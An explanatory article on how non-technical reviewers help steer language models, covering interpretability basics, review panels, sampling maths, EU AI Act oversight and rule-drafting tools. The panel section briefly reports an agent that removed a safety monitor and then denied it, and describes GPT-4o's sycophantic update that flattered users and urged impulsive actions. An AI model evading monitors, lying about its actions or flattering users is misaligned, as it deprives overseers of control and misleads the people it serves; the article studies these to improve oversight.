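# Involving non-technical staff in steering AI behaviour: joint rule-writing, dashboards and the limits of lay review of model internals

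## What non-technical reviewers are asked to judge

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its reply to a question depends on its training and on any instructions its maker has placed ahead of the user's words. Companies that build or deploy these models have to decide how a model should respond to someone describing chest pain or disputing a bill. The engineers who train it are seldom doctors or debt advisers, so the companies consult people with that expertise. A non-technical reviewer judges a model's behaviour as part of their job, without training in machine learning. Many are experts in another field, such as clinicians and lawyers; others work in customer support, policy or product management.

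OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a network of more than 260 physicians, across 60 countries and 26 specialties, who have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses. The company also worked with more than 80 licensed experts on a benchmark (a standard set of tests for comparing models) of mental health conversations, according to *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

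Companies and researchers ask non-technical reviewers whether an output is good, what rule the model should follow, and what the model is doing inside. Reviewers need different evidence to answer each question.

### Outputs, rules and internals

OpenAI's physicians judge whether a model's responses are accurate, clear, complete, suitably cautious and useful, and they flag any that sound too confident or should have told someone to see a doctor. They can judge most of this from the response itself and their medical knowledge. The weakness of this method is that each judgement applies to only one response, and the model may answer differently when the same question is reworded.

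Writing a rule is harder for reviewers than judging an output, because the rule has to work in conversations that nobody has read yet. Companies collect such rules in a behaviour policy, a written document on how a model should respond. *PolicyPad* (2025) describes a tool for drafting these policies in groups. In its study, 22 domain experts, ten of them from mental health, each worked on two sections of a policy. One section dealt with guardrails, the hard rules that keep a model safe and within the law. The experts could immediately try a draft on a policy-informed model, which has the draft among its instructions. They could therefore judge a rule partly by its outputs, by changing a sentence, asking again and reading the new reply.

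Most tools for working with a model's internals are still designed for machine-learning researchers, but some newer ones are not. In the *DimSteer* (2026) study, 16 participants revised drafts by moving sliders connected to the model's internal computation. To make the sliders, the software sampled text for the participant's prompt, found the directions in which the model's internal numbers varied most, and labelled those directions automatically. Someone who moves a slider can see how the draft changes, but will find it much harder to tell whether the label accurately describes what the slider changes inside the model.

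There are still reasons to look inside a model. Its internal activity may contain a guess that the user is a child, and its reply may be a little simpler as a result without revealing that guess. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, but an explanation can sound right without being faithful, that is, without matching what actually produced the answer. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of research on describing model internals, cites several studies in which explanations written by language models were highly plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

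### How a model turns text into output

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) wrote their account of the process in *PatchLens* to accompany a browser tool for people with no background in the field, so it is convenient to follow.

The model's software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. The model then replaces each token with a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every list, partly by using the lists for earlier tokens, but never those for later ones. These intermediate lists are the model's activations.

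After the last layer, one more step converts the final list into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 runs. A chat window shows only the finished text.

Nobody reads activations directly because they contain too many numbers. A small model such as Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. A 20-token question produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers, before the model begins to answer.

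### Features and the sparse autoencoder

Researchers tried to match individual neurons, the units inside a layer, to concepts such as "legal language", but the results were mostly disappointing. Feldhus and Kopf explain that a single neuron often responds to a jumble of unrelated inputs, because models represent a vast number of concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. The more useful unit is a feature, a pattern across the activations that tends to appear with some kind of content and that researchers can measure or adjust.

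A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features. Researchers train it on activations recorded from the language model. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the language model as frozen, meaning that its learned numbers don't change during this training. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) set out the arithmetic in *DECODE*. Here, *x* stands for one activation and *f* for the list of feature strengths.

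- The encoder computes *f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁). For each feature it multiplies the numbers in the activation by a set of learned weights, adds the results together with a constant, and replaces anything below zero with zero (that last step is the ReLU).
- A sparsity penalty during training pushes most of the strengths to zero. Typically fewer than 1% of the features are active on any one input.
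- The decoder computes *W*₂*f* + *b*₂. Each feature has a direction of its own, a list as long as the original activation, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths. Training rewards the autoencoder when this sum comes close to *x*.

The full set of features is called a dictionary, and it has far more features than the activation it decomposes has dimensions, usually 16,384 to 262,144 according to Kim and colleagues. Such a dictionary is usable because it is sparse, meaning that few features are active at once. In the autoencoders used in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how models choose which language to write in, only some hundreds of features are active at once out of tens or hundreds of thousands.

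Researchers don't specify the autoencoder's features in advance, so the features have numbers instead of names, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to. Kim and colleagues describe one feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which a person would take to be about mathematics, and another active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which picks out misspellings. With dictionaries of this size, researchers usually have another language model write a short feature summary from texts on which the feature is strong.

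In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined feature 9463 in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, whose summary is "mentions of coffee and related terms". They wrote sentences with four degrees of connection to coffee and measured how strongly the feature activated on each. The table illustrates the arithmetic using shortened versions of four of their sentences. All its numbers are invented, and the model's activation has three numbers instead of 4,096. In this example, the encoder's weights for the feature are 1, −1 and 2, and its constant is −3.

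| Sentence | Activation at one word (invented) | Calculation | Feature strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| She poured herself a mug of coffee. | "coffee": 2, 1, 3 | 2 − 1 + 6 − 3 = 4 | 4 |
| He thought about brewing an espresso. | "espresso": 1.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5 − 0.5 + 3 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| Many people chat in bistros before work. | "bistros": 1, 0, 1.1 | 1 − 0 + 2.2 − 3 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The quantum fluctuations remain a mystery. | "quantum": 1, 2, 0.5 | 1 − 2 + 1 − 3 = −3 | 0 |

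The real measurements followed the same pattern, with both the highest strength in a sentence and the average of the non-zero strengths rising at each step closer to coffee. However, Ronge and colleagues had picked this feature because its meaning was clear, and some of the others they tested were much less tidy.

A feature's strength is also measured for each token, not for a whole sentence. Llama splits "cappuccino" into several tokens. Ronge and colleagues checked coffee features on this word, and those that responded at all did so only on the token "app". To give a whole sentence a single score, someone has to choose how to combine the token values, such as by taking the maximum or the average.

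### Probes and steering

A probe is a small classifier, simpler than a sparse autoencoder, that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations, such as the user's presumed age. They record activations from conversations where they already know the answer, then fit weights that separate one group from the other. The probe can then score new conversations. Researchers have to choose the property in advance, whereas an autoencoder can reveal properties nobody thought to look for. But they know from the start what a probe is supposed to measure, and Feldhus and Kopf cite work in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes.

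An internal reading is any score computed from a model's activations and shown to a person, whether it comes from a probe or a feature. On its own, it shows only that some information is present in the model. Lincroft and colleagues separate techniques that observe a model's internal state from those that intervene on it, because only an intervention can show that the model uses that information. In their example, a model completing a sentence about the city where the Colosseum stands predicts "Rome". If the experimenter copies in one activation from a run on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the prediction changes to "Paris", which shows that this activation carries enough information to change the answer.

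Steering is a practical use of this kind of intervention. It changes a model's output by adding to or subtracting from the activations while the model runs, often along the direction of one feature. When Ronge and colleagues gave Llama the opening "My favorite drink is", the model named a margarita. With the coffee feature set to 2 (0 leaves the model unchanged), it named coffee. In another test, the unsteered model completed a sentence about a Brazilian crop on the Swedish breakfast table with "100% Arabica coffee". With the feature set to −2, it wrote "100% natural" instead and went on to protein content and muscle gain.

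A company can change what a model does in three ways, through instructions, training or steering. Instructions, such as a behaviour policy in the prompt, change the text the model receives along with the user's message. Training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Steering changes the activations, the numbers the model computes from the text and the weights, without changing either.

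### Two kinds of evidence

Non-technical experts can judge a model's outputs in their own field directly, and often better than the engineers can. A pharmacist who finds the wrong dose in a reply, for example, is reading the same text the patient would have read and doesn't need anyone to interpret it first.

Other people's decisions shape the evidence from model internals before the same pharmacist sees it. Someone chose a layer and trained an autoencoder on it. A language model then described the feature, and Feldhus and Kopf warn that the wording depends heavily on which model writes it and on its prompt. Finally, a designer chose which few of the hundreds of active features to show. Suppose the screen shows "medication safety: high". The pharmacist knows what medication safety is and can judge whether the phrase fits the conversation, but that knowledge doesn't help them judge whether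 the feature responds to medication safety, drug names or the layout of a dosage table.

Non-technical reviewers can also be shown something closer to the model's raw activations, but this brings its own difficulties. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine-learning research. The students used a technique that turns the activation at each layer into the tokens it most resembles. Ten of the thirteen had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the usual way to display the results, but nine of the ten who finished found signs of something interesting in prompts they had written themselves. One had asked the model to complete "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank high in the middle layers before the model settled on "co", presumably for "copilot". The same student was "not sure how I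 could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model's behaviour in general.

Anyone could reasonably have that doubt after a single prompt, and a better interface may not remove it. The team later tested its finished tool against Transformer Explainer, an established teaching tool, with 61 non-experts. Those using the new tool reported less mental effort, and far more of them tried their own prompts (21 of 32, against 1 of 29). The comparison of what the two groups learned was inconclusive.

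## Setting up a review panel and deciding what it can block

Reviewers from different fields can judge different things, so a company that relies on them has to bring them together and decide in advance what happens when one of them objects. If it hasn't decided, it can receive a sound warning and release the model anyway, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

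### Who sits on the panel

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), staff from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and global affairs give input on the Model Spec, the company's published behaviour policy, and dozens of people have written parts of it. A hospital or bank that deploys someone else's model can manage with fewer contributors, but it also needs experts in the field the model will advise on and the support staff who read complaints, two groups that OpenAI doesn't name there.

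The table shows one workable way to divide the decisions.

| Role | Can decide | Needs colleagues to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expert, such as a clinician or debt adviser | Whether a reply is correct and safe in their field | How often the fault occurs, and whether a fix removed it |
| Customer support | Whether users misunderstand a reply, and which complaints recur | Whether complaints reflect all users, since people who miss an error don't report it |
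| Legal and policy staff | Whether a rule fits the law and the company's promises | Whether the model follows the rule |
| Product manager | What the product is for, and what a delay would cost | Whether a medical or legal risk is acceptable |
| Evaluation engineer | How to draw a sample, and what a test score covers | What a good answer looks like in medicine or law |
| Release owner | Whether to release, with the objections in writing | Everything above |

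In discussion, members of a mixed group tend to make claims that their evidence doesn't support. A clinician who has found a dangerous reply will want to say how common the problem is, and an engineer with a high test score will want to say that the advice is sound. The release owner should be one named person who answers for the decision.

A review panel needs more than one expert per field. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a response was desirable or undesirable 71–77% of the time, and some of that agreement would occur by chance because there were only two options. A panel with only one psychiatrist would often mistake a contested opinion for the view of the profession.

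### When the panel meets and what it reads

The panel starts work while the company is drafting or changing its behaviour policy. Members should read the changed wording itself, because a summary can leave out the most important change. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists, among the changes, expanded guidance on controlling and communicating the side effects of the model's actions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) used a comparison of the two versions to find that OpenAI had also moved the section on side effects from the root level, the highest level of authority, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. According to an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted, the move made no practical difference, given what users could already do. That may be right, but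 a panel that had read only the summary would not have known about the move.

Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI had dropped passages on loving humanity and being curious and described this as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz did not consider these passages matters of style. A panel can avoid such surprises by asking the drafter to give a reason for each deletion.

The next meeting comes when a new version of the model is ready to test. Members need whole conversations, the test results with a note of what each test leaves out, and the hands-on testers' remarks in their own words. Before opening the results, they should write down what would make them object, since it's easy to explain away a bad sign when the average is good. The meeting has to happen early enough that the release can still be delayed. Internal readings, if the file contains them, can prompt members to read more conversations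 but shouldn't block a release on their own, because they raise false alarms, as a later section explains.

After an incident, the panel reads what users saw and a timeline of events, and checks its pre-release notes to find out whether anyone had raised the problem. It also needs system logs, because the model's account of events may be false. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a recent case in which, by OpenAI's account, one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

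### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, all focused on its personality and helpfulness. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes them. During one stage of training, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

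OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. This version of the model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before the launch OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

- The offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good.
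- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results with the old one, users seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't explicitly on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.
- The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

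OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time, but none of the tests in the launch process measured whether the model was sycophantic.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

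That was the company's first account of the episode. In it, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers, whom it mentioned only in the fuller account of 2 May. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the first account "relatively thin" in his blog post *2nd May 2025* and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

OpenAI treated the users' approval as a check on the other evidence, but that approval was not fully independent of the model's training. The update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are also one of the measures in the company's A/B tests. A model that has learned to please raters will get good ratings whether or not it has become more useful.

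The testers were experienced model designers at OpenAI who knew the Model Spec well, so the episode is weak evidence that a panel of clinicians or support staff would have caught the problem. It is better evidence that people who read conversations can notice problems that no test covers, and that a company needs to decide beforehand how to handle such remarks.

In the second account, OpenAI promised to approve model behaviour explicitly at each launch and to treat hallucination (invented facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block one. It promised to block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and, in some cases, let users volunteer for an early trial. These promises add reasons to stop a launch but leave open who decides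 when an impression is strong enough to do so.

Outsiders can check such promises only in part. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to compare OpenAI's public statements on sycophancy with its observed actions. Outsiders can trace one commitment in the company's own publications. In May 2025 OpenAI said that its research on users' emotional reliance on the model was not yet part of the deployment process, and in October it said it was adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future releases.

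The testers' warning looks stronger in hindsight than it was. OpenAI doesn't say in its two accounts how often testers had found an earlier update slightly off without any harm following. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers express vague unease about ten of forty updates, and two of those ten turn out to be harmful. Blocking every update that made testers uneasy would stop two bad releases and hold up eight good ones. That may still be worth doing, but one memorable case isn't enough to show it. We also now know the problem was sycophancy, which the testers' remarks may not have suggested to anyone at the time. OpenAI could have asked them for the conversations that felt off, looked for what those had in common and tested for it, which would have taken a few days.

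### Advisory, veto and escalation designs

In an advisory design, the panel reports and the release owner decides. Members can raise a half-formed doubt without halting the release, and the decision stays with someone who also sees the drawbacks of delay, including any faults in the version users would keep in the meantime. The GPT-4o launch shows how this design can fail. A few people gave a vague warning, two sets of numbers were favourable, and nobody had to answer the warning before going ahead.

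A veto lets the panel, or one member of it, stop the release. This prevents the release owner from overriding an objection to meet a deadline. But competent reviewers often disagree. If two clinicians agree on 77% of responses, the top of OpenAI's range, and their agreement on each response is independent, they will agree on all of a set of ten only about 7% of the time. In the other 93% of sets, at least one clinician will have judged at least one response undesirable, so letting either of them block a release over a single bad response would stop nearly everything. OpenAI's reviewers were reading difficult conversations, and agreement on everyday ones is probably higher, but a veto still needs firmer grounds than one response. It could require, for example, that two reviewers independently find the same named fault.

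A veto also probably wouldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update, because people hesitate to use such a drastic power over something that feels slightly off.

An escalation design suits mild doubts better. Any member can file an objection, which pauses the release for a fixed time, say three working days, and goes to a named senior person outside the product team. That person can order more tests, require a fix or release the model, and must give written reasons. This keeps the delay short and gives the company a record to review after an incident. However, the company still makes the final decision, and a senior person who has overruled many objections may read later ones less carefully.

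A company can combine these designs by giving the panel a veto over a short list of faults it defines in advance, such as telling a suicidal user how to obtain a lethal dose, and using escalation for everything else. OpenAI's blocking safety evaluations already work somewhat like such a veto, with a test in place of a panel. During rule drafting, when nothing is about to reach users, advice is usually enough.

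Withdrawing a model should not require the panel's approval. Whoever is on duty needs the authority to restore the previous version without calling a meeting. OpenAI changed its prompt on the same Sunday it recognised the problem, and a panel that needed a quorum would have taken longer.

### How much a panel has to read

Suppose a fault occurs in a share *p* of all conversations, and the panel reads *n* of them, chosen at random. Each has a chance of 1 − *p* of being free of the fault, so the chance that all are free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

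*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that occurs in 1% of conversations, the panel has to read 299 randomly chosen conversations (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up). The table is based on an assumed reading time of three minutes per conversation.

| Share of conversations with the fault | Random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it | Reading time |
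|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,498 hours |

A panel can use the same formula to judge how reassuring a clean result is. After 60 conversations without a fault, the true rate could still be about 5%, because a fault that occurs in 4.9% of conversations would not appear in one out of twenty samples of that size. Dividing 3 by the number of clean conversations gives the approximate upper limit, which is 5% for 60 conversations and 1% for 300.

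Five panel members can review 300 conversations by reading 60 each. Each member then has only a 45% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1% of conversations, so sometimes one member will report an alarming fault that the other four didn't see. It would be a mistake for the chair to dismiss that report as an outlier.

The calculation assumes that readers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they recognise it three times out of four, they need to read 398 conversations instead of 299. Having two people read each conversation helps them catch more faults but doubles the hours.

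Reading a random sample doesn't work for rare subjects. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 299 messages has about a 14% chance of including even one, and the panel needs to see many, since the model will handle most of them correctly. So the company has to find these conversations with an automated detector, which also makes errors. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

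A company can also write or select difficult conversations that are likely to draw out a bad response. OpenAI does this before releases and warns that the error rates on these conversations don't represent ordinary use. A panel should therefore keep a random sample for estimating how common a fault is and a separate set of difficult conversations for finding faults, because it can't calculate a reliable rate if the two are mixed.

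Counting faults is also the wrong method for a change like the one in GPT-4o, where a slight shift in tone may run through thousands of conversations that would each pass on their own. The panel can instead give the same questions to the old and new versions and ask members which reply flatters the user more, without telling them which version wrote it. If the versions were equally flattering, members would pick the new one in 15 or more of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. Comparing 20 pairs takes an afternoon. But somebody has to think of asking about flattery, because a test that asks users which reply they prefer doesn't measure it.

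### What companies say about outside reviewers

Companies publish more about whom they consult than about what happens to the advice. For its 2025 work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI drew on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors from a network of nearly 300 clinicians. These specialists wrote ideal responses, analysed the model's replies, rated the safety of different models and gave general guidance. They found that the new GPT-5 model gave 39–52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o.

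OpenAI describes a five-step process in which it maps the possible harms, begins to measure them, reviews its definitions and policies with outside experts, retrains the model, and continues measuring. (The next section covers its policy workshops with mental-health experts.) The clinicians can have considerable influence through the definitions and ratings, which shape both the training and the tests. However, OpenAI doesn't say whether it would have delayed the release if the clinicians had found no improvement, or whether any of them could have asked for a delay.

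Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final text. OpenAI doesn't identify these people in its description of the process or explain what happens when they disagree. But it reports that real consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely, a practice that would be useful for any panel.

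The October 2026 revision leaves this division of power unchanged. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the model within them. Constantin notes that the company has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to exercise good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. This may change reviewers' work, because the more a model relies on judgement, the less they can learn from reading the rules and the more conversations they have to read.

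In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its constitution, the behaviour policy for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks unnamed "external reviewers" in its acknowledgements for contributions and feedback. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the reviewers came from fields including law, psychology and philosophy. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that the company sought experts in areas where AI models pose higher risks.

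A reviewer who gets a sentence into Claude's constitution has some influence over Claude's behaviour, at least on paper. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, calls the document the final authority on that behaviour and says all other training and instructions should be consistent with it. But Anthropic can rewrite the constitution, so the reviewer's sentence can disappear from the next version. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz thinks the company should be able to rewrite it, because it is too early to make such a text hard to amend.

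Anthropic also said it hoped an external community would arise to critique documents like this one, though that doesn't oblige the company to reply. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues took up the invitation for the Integrity Institute in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, recommending that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law.

In September 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on its draft code of conduct for AI models with Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. People can object before any model has learned from the code, which is an advantage over commenting on a finished document. The consultation is still advisory, and Microsoft chooses what to adopt.

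To judge how binding these reviewers' views are, an outsider would need to know which objections the company overruled, who overruled them and why. A company could publish that list without revealing much about how it trains its models.

### What EU law requires of people who oversee AI

Two articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant to this work. Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025. In its original wording, it requires providers (who develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name) and deployers (who use them professionally) to do their best to ensure that staff who operate or use the systems understand them well enough. They must take into account each person's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the setting in which the system will run, and the people it will affect. The article covers AI systems at every level of risk, including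 ordinary customer-service chatbots.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act softened this duty on companies. A company that still trains its reviewers to the original standard should also meet the softened one. For a review panel, that training would include the sampling arithmetic above and the difference between a model's output and a reading of its internals.

Article 14 is stricter and covers only high-risk systems. These include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or grading students, and AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. The classification depends on the use, so a language model that answers questions about a hospital's opening hours isn't high-risk, but the same model normally would be if the hospital used it to rank job applicants.

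The provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
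- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An adviser the company is free to ignore would not have the necessary authority.

The amendments postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, they do not yet bind anyone. When they do, a pre-release panel won't satisfy them by itself, because Article 14 is about people who watch a system in operation and can step in. A company with a high-risk system will need both the panel and these overseers, whose training could sensibly start with the panel's notes on known faults.

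## Writing rules for a model with domain experts

Clinicians and lawyers know what a good answer in their field looks like, but few have written instructions for a language model. A sentence that a colleague would understand at once may have no effect on a model, or far too strong an effect. Experts therefore need to see how a draft rule affects the model while they are still writing it. OpenAI's first long attempt to write rules with clinicians didn't allow this.

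### The OpenAI workshops of 2024

Between January and April 2024, OpenAI and outside researchers held 19 online workshops with nine mental-health experts in the United States to write rules for how a model should answer people who ask about their mental health. *PolicyPad* reports that the experts mostly sorted example user messages into categories in the earlier weeks, and later drafted, merged and voted on rules in a shared spreadsheet.

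The experts' biggest obstacle was that they had no model to try the rules on. For example, they wrote a rule against minimising a user's feelings. A therapist may do this to good effect, but they thought a model couldn't tell when it would help. They never found out whether the rule worked. One expert remarked that a rule can sound good and still have consequences nobody foresaw. They could have experimented with a public chatbot online, but the researchers saw no one do so. They may have been too busy, or may not have known how to give a chatbot standing instructions.

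The experts also spent a lot of time on wording. In *Policy Prototyping for LLMs*, an earlier account of the same workshops, Feng, Cheong and colleagues (2024) quote one expert who said that naming the themes took up most of the group's time. They advise experts to settle what the model should do first and polish the wording later, when software can do much of the work. That seems right for grammar and headings, but the experts should also read the polished version, because an edit for style can easily remove the condition that made a rule safe.

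Discussion went better when the group had a scenario (an example conversation between a user and a model) to work from. In one scenario, the user mentioned dark thoughts. One expert wanted the model to ask how severe the thoughts were and how long they had lasted. A second suggested asking the user to rate how safe they felt from zero to ten, and a third wanted the model to ask what the user could pay for therapy so that it could suggest a suitable service.

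These observations come from researchers who had no comparison group and who went on to build a tool for the problems they reported. But people in other jobs describe the same obstacle. For *Canvil*, Feng, Liao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 designers at a large technology company, most of whom couldn't adjust the model themselves. One said that asking engineers for a change and seeing the result could take a couple of weeks.

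### The co-design loop

In the last three workshops, the experts tried prototypes of a drafting tool that became PolicyPad. PolicyPad supports a co-design loop, in which reviewers repeatedly draft a rule, see how the model responds under it, and revise it.

1. **Choose realistic scenarios.** Each contains the conversation so far, the user's latest message and the model's latest reply. The choice matters because a group tends to write rules about whatever its scenarios contain. A set made up only of crises will produce a policy that treats everyone as if they were in one.
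2. **Draft a rule.** The group writes in a shared document, with a few standards for a good rule at the top. The three that the researchers supplied were that a rule should be clear and precise, say when it applies, and draw on professional practice.
3. **Run the policy-informed model.** The tool generates a new reply under the draft. Each expert can do this in a private side panel and continue the conversation to see what happens later. Replies vary from run to run, so one good reply proves little. If the model breaks a rule in one run out of five, three replies will still all look fine about half the time.
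4. **Edit a bad answer.** The group opens the reply in the shared document and rewrites it together.
5. **Turn the edit into a rule.** A second language model compares the two replies, reads the current policy and suggests a rule that would have led to the edited one. The group can accept, change or reject it.
6. **Re-run all the scenarios.** A rule that repairs one reply can spoil another.
7. **Record the version.** The group can then compare replies under the old and new wording. It should also note who objected to a change and why.

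In an earlier tool, *ConstitutionMaker* (2023), a user praises, criticises or rewrites one of three candidate replies, and the tool converts this feedback into a rule. Fourteen employees of a large technology company wrote an average of 6.78 rules per chatbot with the tool and 4.42 with a version that lacked the feedback features.

The extra rules weren't always better. One participant liked that a travel bot asked questions before making suggestions, and chose a comment praising it for asking about the budget. The tool turned this into the rule "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options", and the bot then asked only about the budget. Participants who wrote rules unaided tended to be too vague. One wrote "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences", but had wanted the bot to ask about preferences and allergies before planning meals. Another participant asked for at least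 ten recommendations in one rule and exactly one in a later rule, and the bot alternated between them. Re-running every scenario can expose all three faults if the scenarios include conversations other than the one that inspired the rule.

The same study suggests that people rely on the tool more when they approve of a reply. Of the 40 rules that came from praise, 37 began with a reason the tool had offered, while participants wrote the initial reason themselves for 20 of the 28 rules that came from criticism. This supports starting from a bad answer, because experts are then more likely to supply the reason themselves.

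Canvil covers less of the loop. It is a form inside a design program, with separate fields for the model's role, audience, instructions, guardrails and examples. Seventeen designers in six groups used it on a meal planner. One wrote a guardrail for users in Turkey that ruled out pork and alcohol and asked for meals before dawn and after dusk during Ramadan. The designers could test their text immediately, but they were unsure how much detail each field needed or how it would affect the model. Feng and colleagues had no comparison tool, so their study shows that designers can write and test rules, but not that the rules were good. The Ramadan rule applies to all users in Turkey based on a short description, so somebody who knows those users should check it.

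### One rule through two rounds

One group of mental-health experts in the *PolicyPad* evaluation started from the standard about professional practice. This led them to motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which the therapist listens, reflects back what the client says and helps the client find their own reasons to change. The first version of their rule required the model to repeat or paraphrase what the user said.

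The group listed the situations in which a therapist has to break confidentiality: an immediate risk of harm to the user or others; suicidal thoughts, urges or behaviour; and self-injury without suicidal intent. They said the model should avoid motivational interviewing in these situations.

The table applies both versions to three invented users.

| User | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
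| Drinks every night and half wants to stop | Reflects the user's mixed feelings, as a counsellor might | The same |
| Plans to end their life tonight | Paraphrases the plan and loses time | Drops the technique, leaving other rules to supply crisis help |
| "Can't do this any more" after a bad week at work | Reflects the user's exhaustion | Depends on whether the model takes the phrase as suicidal |

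The second version is clearly safer, but the third user's conversation shows why it needs another revision. The group might tell the model to ask what the user means before choosing an approach, then rerun all three conversations.

A model can also misapply an exception that is clear to a person. In *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024), counsellors wrote rules for simulated patients on whom trainees could practise. In a pilot, raters found 55 of 276 replies (20%) less than satisfactory at following the rules and suiting the conversation. The model, GPT-4, sometimes applied a rule when its condition was not met. For example, it was told to respond hesitantly to encouragement, but it also hesitated when nobody had encouraged it.

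Louie and colleagues reduced such errors by having the model turn each rule into yes-or-no questions, check which questions applied to the conversation, and revise its reply if any answer was no. Current models probably make fewer of these errors, but experts can still borrow the method by writing two scenarios for every exception to a rule, one in which the exception applies and one in which it almost does.

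### What the PolicyPad evaluation measured

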